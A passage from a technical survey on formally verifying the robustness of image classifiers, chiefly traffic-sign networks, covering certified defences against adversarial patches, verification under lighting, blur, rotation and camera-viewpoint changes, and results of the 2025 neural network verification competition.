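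Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, favouring central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended networks' accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Under actual attacks, the defended networks classified 80.9% and 85.7% of the images correctly, although the attacker had optimised the patches against the undefended classifier. The experiment used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. Even so, these networks are much closer to usable sign classifiers than the ones OccRob verified.

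The certificate has another weakness on the road, where no one knows whether an image is clean. Earlier masking defences certify a camera image only if every masked version gets the same label as the unmasked one. If a patch has changed the label, masking the patch restores the correct one, so the labels disagree and the defence can never certify the correct label, even though it may still recover it. Zhou and colleagues show this for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and propose MRCert to address the problem.

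MRCert uses up to four masks at a time. It first checks whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks. If the label changes, MRCert looks for one mask after which adding two more never changes the label, which suggests that the first mask covers the patch. It certifies the recovered label if adding a third doesn't change it either. The method assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size. The table gives the results for 32×32 patches on ImageNet, as percentages of clean test images. The last column gives the percentage that remain certifiable after any single patch is added.

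| Defence | Correct on clean images | Certified | Certified even once patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE (masking) | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| VOT-CrossCert (smoothing) | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| MRCert (masking) | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

With smaller patches of 16×16 pixels, MRCert's last figure rises to 38.7%. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Among those whose label the patch changed, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% with the smaller patches and 24.8% with the larger ones. PatchCURE certified the correct label for none of them. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is too slow for a sign that the car passes within a few seconds, though a sign classifier is a smaller network with fewer classes.

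*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It needs only one round of masks, which together cover every possible patch position exactly k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree, CertMask returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is no such label.

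The published proofs concern the coverage of patch positions, and the voting rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose there are 100 masks, six of which hide the patch and yield the correct label. If one of the other 94 also yields the correct label and the remaining 93 all yield the same wrong one, the correct label has seven votes. No label has exactly six, so the rule outputs the majority label, which is wrong. Lyu and colleagues don't show that such a patch exists for a real network, but a certificate has to rule it out. Until a proof also covers the voting rule, the 75.5% is better read as a claim than as a guarantee.

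### When a covered sign should lose its label

All these methods require the label to stay the same under every patch in the set. This requirement is wrong for some patches. If a patch hides the digits of a 30 sign and an 80 sign so that the two images become identical, any network, however it is trained, must give both the same label and get at least one wrong. The size and position of the patch therefore set an upper limit on verified accuracy, whichever verifier is used.

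The gain from mask-aware training raises this question. If two masks cover the digits, a network that still classifies the sign as "30" must be using something else, such as a fragment of a digit left visible or a pattern in how the dataset was photographed. A fragment is legitimate evidence, but a pattern in the dataset may not hold on other roads. Saxena and colleagues don't report how many speed limit signs their retrained networks certify, so the overall figure of 60% doesn't show which of these the networks use.

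A multiform patch can also change what an image depicts. A few dark pixels on the left side of the 3 on a 30 sign can close it into an 8, and a person would then also read 80. The three-pixel network has the same problem. The row (0.5, 0, 0.5) is a counterexample to robustness against a black patch on a plain surface, but it is also an accurate picture of a surface with a dark line, for which "edge" is the right answer. Guo and colleagues say that the counterexamples they display preserve the meaning of the sign, which anyone can check by eye. Nobody checks this for every image in a perturbation set, and a solver cannot determine whether an image keeps its meaning.

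One remedy is to choose the patches more carefully, for example by excluding positions that cover most of a digit. This requires someone to mark the essential parts of each sign, and the result depends on their judgment. Another remedy is to add an "unreadable" label and weaken the property, so that every image in the set must receive either the original label or "unreadable". The query hardly changes, except that a counterexample is now an image on which another sign class scores at least as high as both permitted labels. A network that always outputs "unreadable" would satisfy this property, so the verification result would also need to include the network's accuracy on clean signs.

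Masking defences that only detect patches already work in a similar way. They raise a warning whenever a single mask changes the label, and leave the decision to the rest of the system. On signs, this would cause many false alarms, because one central mask alone made the normally trained small network misread more than half of the clean test images.

How serious an "unreadable" answer is depends on the rest of the driving system. A car that can't read a speed limit can keep to the last one it knew or consult a map, but a car that misses a stop sign has no such fallback. The property could reflect this by forbidding only the dangerous confusions, such as reading 30 as 80, and tolerating the reverse. A verifier can handle any such list of forbidden labels, and a shorter list makes the proof easier. But the list has to come from an analysis of what the car does with each label, which the test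 images don't show.

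## Lighting, blur and camera movement as sets of images

Dusk, vibration or a bend in the road changes every pixel at once, whereas a patch replaces only a few. Because a single cause produces all these changes, they follow a common pattern, which a pixel box does not capture since it bounds each pixel separately.

### Why pixel boxes suit physical changes badly

If a change in light shifts all three pixels of the example by the same amount b, the row becomes (0.5 + b, 0.5 + b, 0.5 + b). The brightness never falls from left to right, so the margin stays at 0.25 for every b. The smallest pixel box that contains these rows for shifts of up to 0.1 is the earlier box with ε = 0.1. That box also contains rows that a uniform change in light can't produce from the example, such as (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). The true worst margin in the box is 0.05, but linear bounds give −0.05, so a fast verifier returns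 "unknown" for a change that can't affect the label. Once the maximum shift reaches 0.125, an exact verifier fails too, because the box then contains real counterexamples.

In a 32×32 colour image the mismatch is far greater. Shifting the whole image's brightness by up to 25 levels in either direction gives 51 possible images. The box around them contains 51³⁰⁷² images, nearly all of which look like the photograph with added grain. The box needs ε = 0.5 to include a photograph taken in half the light, because white pixels drop from 1 to 0.5, and a box that size allows a mid-grey pixel to take any value.

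*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) also criticizes current verifiers because they mostly change each input value independently, and so don't capture the coordinated changes produced by filters and other systematic transformations.

The remedy is to describe the change by a few parameters p, such as the brightness shift b, and put layers that compute the altered image g(p) in front of the classifier F, as OccRob does for patches. The verifier then analyses F(g(p)) as a function of p.

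The verifier also has to track p through the network. Interval bounds lose p as soon as they compute a range for each pixel, leaving only the pixel box. Linear bounds express z1 in terms of b, as (0.5 + b) − (0.5 + b) = 0, and prove the exact margin of 0.25.

### Brightness, contrast and colour

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built such layers for several changes of lighting and colour. For a brightness shift b and a contrast change c, a pixel value x becomes (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLUs do the cutting:

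x′ = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

Because x is a known constant, the expression inside each ReLU is affine in b and c, so the bounding step needs no change. A ReLU is unstable only if its pixel reaches the cut-off for some values of b and c in their range but not for others.

The row (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 0.05. A contrast change multiplies both drops by 1 + c and a brightness shift doesn't change them, so the margin is 0.05 − 0.2c as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1. Cutting pixel values off at 0 and 1 never makes the drops larger, so the label holds for every c below 0.25, whatever the brightness.

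Colour changes work in a similar way after a conversion to hue, saturation and lightness. On a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6, the red component of a pure colour at position h is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

The red value stays at 1 for the first sixth of the colour wheel, falls to 0 over the second, and rises again over the fifth. Green and blue have similar formulas, and fixed factors for each pixel turn the pure colour back into the pixel's own shade.

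Mohapatra and colleagues compared these layers with pixel boxes that had a separate width for each pixel, which is the fairer baseline, and used the same underlying verifiers for both. One of their networks classifies GTSRB signs with four fully connected layers of 256 neurons and is 94% to 95% accurate. The table gives the average change they could prove harmless on this kind of network, with saturation and lightness on scales from 0 to 1.

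| Change | Pixel box | Colour layer | Colour layer, range split into parts | Smallest harmful change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For lightness, the layer and the splitting together extended the provable range 66-fold. A grid search found harmful changes just beyond the proved ranges, so those ranges can't be extended much further. But the averages come from only 200 images, and each query ruled out one randomly chosen wrong label instead of all 42. Much of the hue range is also irrelevant to a car, because a shift of 139° turns a red border green.

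Each of these layers applies one setting to the whole image. A tree's shadow over the right-hand pixel might turn the uniform row into (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which has a margin of −0.05. No brightness or contrast setting produces that row from a uniform one, so a proof for b and c doesn't cover it, however wide their ranges.

### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights form a kernel, which is the same thing as the filter of a convolutional layer. In a verification query the photograph is fixed and the kernel varies, so the blurred image is linear in the kernel's weights. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses this linearity for camera shake, box blur and sharpening. It makes each kernel a linear function of a strength parameter while preserving the properties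 the kernel should have.

For a row of pixels, the simplest version of a box blur has the kernel

(t/3, 1 − 2t/3, t/3)

with a strength t between 0 and 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the overall brightness stays the same. If m is the average of a pixel and its two neighbours, the blurred pixel is x + t(m − x). The whole transformation is then a single affine layer with one input, and it needs no relaxation.

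The row (0.5, 0.5, 0), which the example network labels "edge", shows the effect. If the end pixels repeat beyond the border, the blurred row is (0.5, 0.5 − t/6, t/6). Then z1 = t/6 and z2 = 0.5 − t/3. Neither is negative at any strength, so both ReLUs are stable. Their sum is 0.5 − t/6, which falls to 0.33 at full strength but stays above the threshold of 0.25, so the label is "edge" at every strength. Blurring changes no pixel by more than 1/6, but a pixel box of that size would also contain (0.34, 0.34, 0.16), which the network labels "plain surface".

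When the kernel is long, a linear strength parameter doesn't reproduce the blur from smaller camera movements. At half strength, it produces a sharp sign with a faint, long smear over it, like a double exposure, whereas a camera that moved half as far would record a shorter smear. Covering both kinds of image requires a separate query for each smear length.

Blurred images are usually noisy too, because cameras add noise in poor light. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) introduces VeriDou, which lets the blur kernel vary over a continuous space instead of following one predefined pattern, and adds independent noise to each pixel. The verifier proved 156 to 185 queries with one-pattern motion blur, depending on the blur angle, but only 53 to 126 with the combined perturbations. The combined set is larger, so a drop was inevitable, but such a large drop suggests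 that many networks that withstand a single predefined blur fail when the blur varies and noise is added.

### Rotation and translation

When an image rotates, the values move to new positions, and most of these fall between the pixels of the grid. To find the value of a new pixel (i, j), the software turns its position back by the angle θ. Measured from the centre of the image, the old position is

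i₀ = i cos θ + j sin θ, j₀ = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

It then takes a weighted average of the original pixels around that point, a method known as bilinear interpolation:

x′(i, j) = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |i₀ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |j₀ − l|)

The sum runs over all original pixels (k, l), but at most four have a weight above zero. Translation uses the same average with i₀ = i − v₁ and j₀ = j − v₂. As θ increases, a pixel's value changes nonlinearly, with a kink wherever the old position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

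Mohapatra and colleagues enclosed such functions with linear bounds in a single pass. On the GTSRB network, this verified rotations of only 0.04° on average. They showed one reason for this: when a linear-bound verifier verifies a set of images in one pass, it also verifies every blend of them. This doesn't weaken the results for brightness shifts, because those images already lie on a straight line. But a blend of an arrow sign at 0° and at 90° contains two faint arrows, and a network may well label it differently. They therefore split the range into intervals of 0.5°, each with 100 subdivisions that share one relaxation to save time. The average verified rotation rose to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which a grid search found errors.

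DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, computes the bounds more carefully. It treats the whole transformation as one function and looks for one straight line below the pixel's curve and one above it. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes its three steps.

Translating the three-pixel row shows them without trigonometry. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) slides right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 2, and its leftmost value fills the vacated positions. The right-hand pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at t = 1 and returns to 0.5 at t = 2.

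1. DeepG computes the value at a few sample points and fits the best line below them. With samples at t = 0 and t = 2 the line is flat at 0.5, which is wrong everywhere in between.
2. It bounds how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Here the limit, called a Lipschitz constant, is 0.2 per pixel of movement.
3. It lowers the line until no error is possible. At the midpoint the curve lies 0.2 below the line. The ends are one pixel away, so the curve could lie up to 0.2 lower still, and the line has to drop by 0.4, to 0.1.

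The bound of 0.1 is sound but loose. If DeepG halves the interval, the curve lies 0.1 below the line at each new midpoint and can fall by at most another 0.1. The line then needs to drop only to 0.3, which is exact. DeepG keeps splitting the worst part until the possible excess is below a chosen tolerance. It does the same for every pixel and for the upper line.

An ordinary verifier uses the lines as the first layer's bounds. Because the lines depend on θ, they preserve much of how the pixels vary together, although each pixel can still vary separately between its own two lines.

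DeepG is slow because it solves a linear program for each pixel and then splits the parameter interval step by step. Cohen and colleagues replaced both procedures in Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line passes through at least one sample point, so a graphics processor can use a formula to check all the candidate lines. Super-DeepG also splits the interval into equal parts from the start. For rotations of handwritten digits by up to 30° in either direction, both methods verified 98 of 100 images, but Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG.

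Both versions first divide the range of angles into intervals and verify each separately. The width of these intervals matters more than how tight the lines are. With 6° intervals, Super-DeepG verified 86 of the 100 digits, and a rival method with tighter, piecewise bounds verified 91. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG verified 98.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, had earlier favoured speed over precision. Their verifier, FGV, was 60 to 42,600 times faster than its predecessors, fast enough to run during training to make the network easier to verify. They also report the first verification of geometric robustness for an autonomous-driving network. But FGV depends on the network being trained with it. On a network for small colour photographs trained without FGV, it proved robustness to rotations of up to 10° for at most 23% of images,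 however finely Cohen and colleagues divided the range. Super-DeepG proved it for 65%. On a network trained for FGV, both reached about 63%.

Fine division is practical only with very few parameters. Rotations of up to 30° in either direction, in steps of 1°, make 60 intervals. Translations of up to one pixel in each direction, in steps of 0.2 pixels, make 100 squares. Proving every combination of the two would take 6,000 cases per image, and including changes in brightness would add more.

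A verifier may be unnecessary for a single parameter if every distinct image can be tested. Mohapatra and colleagues ran every whole-pixel translation in under half a second per sign. Rotation also produces a finite number of distinct images, because a camera rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that rotation cannot be tested exhaustively because a counterexample might lie between any two tested angles, but this is true only if the images are real-valued. If each of the 3,072 values in a small image crosses 50 levels as the angle changes, there are at most about 150,000 different images, which a graphics processor can classify quickly. This requires locating every crossing exactly, though, and with two parameters the number of images can exceed ten billion.

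### Changes of viewpoint

Rotating and shifting a picture doesn't reproduce what happens when the camera itself turns or moves. Seen at an angle, the nearer side of a sign looks larger and its parallel edges converge. For a flat object, the map between two such views is a *homography*, which sends a position (u, v) to

u₀ = (a₁u + a₂v + a₃)/(c₁u + c₂v + c₃)

v₀ = (b₁u + b₂v + b₃)/(c₁u + c₂v + c₃).

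The division creates the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive the nine coefficients from the movement of the camera. As a matrix,

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, R is the camera's rotation, t its change of position, n the direction the flat surface faces and d the distance to it. H maps the old view to the new one, so the verifier uses its inverse to look up each new pixel. If the camera only turns sideways by an angle ψ (yaw), the old column of a pixel is

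u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the central column.

Durand and colleagues follow DeepG's steps to compute the bounds, with changes taken partly from the rival piecewise method. A division by zero would make the curve infinitely steep, but in their tests this happens only at yaw angles of 72° or more, far outside the range of interest. The old column changes fastest either at one end of the range or at one known angle in between, so a formula gives the Lipschitz constant. They also bound each side of the curve with two lines instead of one. In the sliding-row example, the larger of 0.5 − 0.2t and 0.1 + 0.2t matches the pixel's curve exactly.

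They also estimate the correction from the two ends of an interval instead of its midpoint. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the line at the ends, w is the width and L is the Lipschitz constant, the error in between is at most (e₁ + e₂ + Lw)/2. For the flat line at 0.5, this gives the exact correction, (0 + 0 + 0.2 · 2)/2 = 0.2, without splitting the interval. On rotations of up to 5°, their implementation took 7 seconds per digit, compared with 88 for the older piecewise method.

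The bounds then go to VENUS, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. Durand and colleagues applied it to 100 images from each of three datasets, using competition networks not trained for changes of viewpoint. The table gives the percentage proved robust.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
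| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

On digits, the share of images proved robust to yaw was 76% at 1° and fell to zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to detect whether a 32×32-pixel image shows a runway. They proved it robust on 16% of its test images for camera movements of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of 1°.

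The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign queries, so the zeros for signs don't mean that every sign has a counterexample. VENUS is also complete only for the set it receives. That set is a relaxation, so it can contain misclassified images that no camera position produces. Dividing the 5° into smaller intervals, as Cohen and colleagues did for rotations, would tighten the set and might allow more queries to be proved. Durand and colleagues attribute the zeros to the network, which is known to be fragile even under small pixel changes. This seems plausible, since the other two networks passed most roll queries with the same method.

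The angles also depend on the focal length, which Durand and colleagues estimated so that the perturbations would look reasonable. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a yaw of 5° shifts the picture by about 130 pixels, several times the width of a typical GTSRB crop. In a car, the detector would redraw its box around the sign, so the classifier's input would contain only the remaining distortion and any error in the box. A realistic query would include both, with a range for the box error taken from measurements of the detector.

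Camera movement can also bring in pixels from outside the original photograph, whose values are unknown. Durand and colleagues filled them with black. For yaw of up to 2.5°, filling them with a reflection of the picture across its border instead raised the share of small photographs for which the proof succeeded from 34% to 42%, but made no difference for traffic signs.

### Scenes that are not flat

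If a camera only rotates, the homography is correct for any scene, because depth doesn't affect how points shift in the image. Once the camera changes position, the homography is correct only for points on one plane. A sign is flat, but the crop around it usually includes trees or buildings further away. If a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, a sign 20 m away shifts by 7.5 pixels and a tree 40 m away by half as much, but the homography shifts both by the same amount. It also leaves out any object that comes between the camera and the sign.

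The formulas for camera movement must also assume the right plane. Those that Durand and colleagues give for forward, sideways and vertical movement describe a horizontal surface below the camera, such as a road marking. Moving the camera sideways slants the image of such a surface. An upright sign seen straight on would only shift sideways, and forward movement would only enlarge it. If the tests on GTSRB images used these formulas, their results for changes of position apply to signs painted on the road rather than to upright ones.

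Giving each point its own depth removes the flat-scene assumption. A point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, and f·X/(Z − s) pixels from it after the camera moves forward by s. This calculation requires a point cloud, a list of the positions and colours of all visible surfaces. Hu and colleagues have published several methods of this kind. Most use smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over random camera positions and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability instead of certainty.

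Their work also led to MetaRoom, a benchmark for camera motion in indoor scenes. Kaulen and colleagues list it among the tasks of the 2025 competition, with entries from α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum. Including depth makes the bounds more realistic but harder to compute. When a near object moves in front of a far one, the value of a pixel jumps, and no Lipschitz constant can bound the jump. Verification would also require a point cloud for every sign, which a car's maps may not contain in enough detail.

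### How wide the proved ranges are

The table lists the widest results for each kind of change. The GTSRB figures for lightness and image rotation are averages over images, and most of the others are the share of test images proved robust over a fixed range.

| Change | Parameters | Range | Result | Network and data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 1 | 0.33 on average | harmless for one wrong label | fully connected, GTSRB | Mohapatra and colleagues |
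| Motion blur | 1 | strength of a fixed kernel | 156 to 185 queries proved | competition networks | *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* |
| Rotation of the image | 1 | 31.5° on average | harmless for one wrong label | fully connected, GTSRB | Mohapatra and colleagues |
| Rotation of the image | 1 | ±30° | 98% | trained on adversarial examples, MNIST | Cohen and colleagues |
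| Rotation of the image | 1 | ±10° | 65% | trained on adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Rotation of the image | 1 | ±5° | 18% | competition network, TinyImageNet | Cohen and colleagues |
| Translation | 2 | ±1 pixel each way | 98% | trained on adversarial examples, MNIST | Cohen and colleagues |
| Camera yaw | 1 | 0° to 5° | 25% | two hidden layers of 256, MNIST | Durand and colleagues |
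| Camera yaw | 1 | 0° to 5° | 0% | convolutional, GTSRB | Durand and colleagues |

TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes, and networks often misclassify even its unaltered images. The network trained for FGV, for instance, classifies only about 26% of them correctly. A share of 18% is therefore a better result here than it would be on an easier dataset.

All these results also depend on the program that computes the bounds. In April 2026 Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left the slope of the candidate line out of the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too small, the line may not drop far enough, and the set omits images that the camera can produce. The verifier can't detect this because it receives only the bounds.

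### Perturbation sets drawn by a trained network

Snow on a sign and dirt on a lens have no known short formula, but engineers can train a generator, a network that takes the original photograph and a few numbers z and produces an altered version. They train it on pairs of photographs with and without the change, then place it in front of the classifier and verify the combined network for all z in a box. The perturbation set is the set of images the generator produces from that box.

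*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study on a network that detects wildfires, uses a learned layer to approximate a known formula for blur. The sensor's manufacturer supplied the exact formula, but it contains operations that current verifiers don't support. The engineers sampled the formula's four parameters (two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target), computed the resulting images and trained a network to reproduce them. They consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

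The verifier can account for this kind of error in the proof. If the generator is never wrong by more than η at any pixel, the verifier can add a pixel box of size η to its output. Suppose a generator imitates the uniform brightness shift of the three-pixel row with an error of up to 0.02. The errors at two pixels can then differ by at most 0.04, so the margin is at least 0.21. But η has to hold for every setting of the parameters, and a small error on sampled settings doesn't rule out a larger one between them. With an exact formula, one could try to bound the error everywhere, much as DeepG does for its lines.

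Snow and dirt have no exact formula to compare with. If all the training photographs were taken on overcast days, the generator may learn to darken the whole sign evenly and never draw a cast shadow. The classifier could then pass every query and still misread the row (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The generator may also draw images that no weather produces, and a counterexample among these may be irrelevant to real driving.

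Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid a separate generator by adding an encoder to the classifier and verifying the classifier in the encoder's compressed description of the image. Durand and colleagues call this very efficient but note that it changes the network. The method also leaves the question of coverage open, because a range of compressed descriptions still has to correspond to a range of real conditions.

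Engineers can test coverage by taking new photographs of snow-covered signs and searching for the z that reproduces each one most closely. If the generator comes within η of all of them, the proof covers those photographs. For other photographs of snow-covered signs, the test again gives only a statistical estimate of coverage.

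## How large a network can be verified

Many of the previous section's proofs for visible changes concern small networks, some with only two hidden layers. The networks in cars are much larger. People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the weights and constants learned in training, but this number is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify.

### What makes a query expensive

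In a convolutional network, the layers with the fewest parameters can cause the most work for a verifier, which has to bound the ReLUs and may have to split the unstable ones. The image classifier VGG16 has 138 million parameters. About 103 million of them belong to one fully connected layer, which feeds only 4,096 ReLUs. The first two convolutional layers have fewer than 39,000 parameters between them but feed 6.4 million ReLUs, because they apply the same small filters at every position of a 224×224 image.

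The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on the image and the perturbation set. For the row (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), both ReLUs of the three-pixel network have an input of 0.1, and a pixel box of size ε moves each input by at most 2ε. Up to ε = 0.05, both ReLUs stay active, the network is linear on the whole box, and one calculation gives the exact worst margin, 0.05 − 2ε. For the uniform row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), both inputs are zero, so both ReLUs are unstable for every ε > 0 and verification needs case splits.

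Li and Nguyen built a benchmark called Relusplitter around this effect. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

If z lies between 0.1 and 0.5, an ordinary ReLU is always active and outputs z. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs, so linear bounds allow an output of up to 0.4 at z = 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 queries, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, so these totals don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the rewriting.

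The number of inputs that can vary also affects how large a network can be verified. With two inputs, a verifier can cut each range into 100 parts and bound 10,000 small boxes, most of which leave few ReLUs unstable. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and cutting each range in two would give 2^3072 boxes, so the verifier has to split ReLUs instead. Some queries on the five-input ACAS Xu networks originally took days, but in 2025 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

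Depth makes the bounds looser because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. One of the competition's networks has 19 convolutional layers. If each layer widened its ranges by 10% more than necessary, the ranges after the last one would be about six times too wide. Depth also lengthens the backward passes described earlier.

The table compares five benchmarks from the competition. In each cGAN network, a generator produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network uses the image to estimate that distance.

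| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

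The networks with the fewest parameters have the lowest share of solved queries, partly because the benchmarks' designers chose the queries in the last two rows for their difficulty. The transformers are also hard to verify regardless of size, because a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them by multiplying computed values together. Unlike a ReLU, a product doesn't become linear when the verifier splits its input ranges, so the verifier can only keep narrowing them.

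### The rules of the 2025 competition

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven teams' tools on rented servers of equal cost, and each team chose between servers with a graphics processor and one with a 64-core processor. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final queries. Tools earned no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

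The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, regardless of the number of queries. The main ranking adds up the scores on 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. Nine others, including several of the large vision benchmarks, form an extended track.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 |
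| 2 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1,430.2 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 |
| 5 | NNV | ImageStars | 796.4 |
| 6 | nnenum | ImageStars | 740.3 |
| 7 | SobolBox | sampling and local search | 593.3 |

A tool scores nothing on a benchmark it doesn't enter, so the ranking also favors tools that enter more benchmarks. SobolBox entered only nine of the 16, and nnenum entered 11. Unlike the others, SobolBox samples the perturbation set and reports a property as proved when its samples suggest that no counterexample exists. This is unsound, as its developer acknowledges.

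### Results on image classifiers

The next table gives how many queries each of the three leading tools proved, refuted and left unanswered, in that order. The published totals don't separate timeouts from "unknown" answers. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 87 / 25 / 84 | 61 / 25 / 114 |
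| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 116 / 37 / 46 | 68 / 35 / 97 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 18 | 17 / 1 / 0 | – | 13 / 1 / 4 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 67 / 0 / 133 | 83 / 0 / 117 |
| Binarised networks, GTSRB | 45 | 0 / 43 / 2 | – | – |

NeuralSAT also received penalties on four CIFAR-100 queries and one TinyImageNet query, for either wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The other two tools made no errors on these benchmarks.

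ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The larger of the two ResNets for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, is almost a standard ResNet-18, a commonly used design. Each ResNet query had a time limit of 100 seconds, so some of the unanswered ones might be solvable with more time.

The ResNet and transformer figures come from filtered sets of images, so they are not verified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three benchmarks and removed the images that plain linear bounds can verify. For the transformers, the team also removed every image on which a strong attack found a counterexample, which is why no tool refuted any transformer query. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 queries have known counterexamples, and the team kept these queries to catch unsound tools. A verifier would prove a larger share of an unfiltered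 test set than of these filtered sets, but the results don't show how much larger.

On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 queries, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 queries, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19. The main scoring credited both answers. The organisers published a second scoring, which accepts a counterexample if it violates the property to within one millionth, because rounding can differ between computers. Under this rule, 19 of NNV's results were wrong, its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0, and it dropped behind nnenum overall. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the tool may have used it here. The figure of 190 is therefore not good evidence that such networks can be verified.

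VGG16 is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Although the network has millions of ReLUs, a single pixel can affect only 576 of them in the first layer (a 3×3 neighbourhood in each of 64 maps) and 1,600 in the second. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries and nnenum solved 15. This is progress since 2020, when Tran and colleagues could verify VGG16 only on very short segments between two images. However, the benchmark's description doesn't state how far each value may change, so even the queries that change every value may allow only tiny changes.

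The traffic sign benchmark is the closest to a car's task, and its results are the worst. It uses three binarised networks that Postovan and Erașcu designed for the 43 GTSRB classes. The most accurate classifies 96.45% of the German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of the Belgian ones and 81.50% of the Chinese ones, even though the Belgian and Chinese images show only sign types that also exist in Germany. The benchmark tests each network on three random images at five values of ε (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), which gives 45 queries of up to 480 seconds each.

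α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 and proved none. Only nine queries use ε = 1, so even at this size at least seven of the nine images must have a counterexample. At least one of these affects the most accurate network, because only three of the nine queries concern it and only two queries in total went unanswered. If the brightness scale is as assumed, a change of one level per value can turn one sign into another on a network that is right 96% of the time. (An image that the network already misreads could also count as refuted, if the property uses the true label.) A likely reason is that a binarised neuron near its threshold jumps from −1 to +1 after a minimal change, while a ReLU's output changes gradually.

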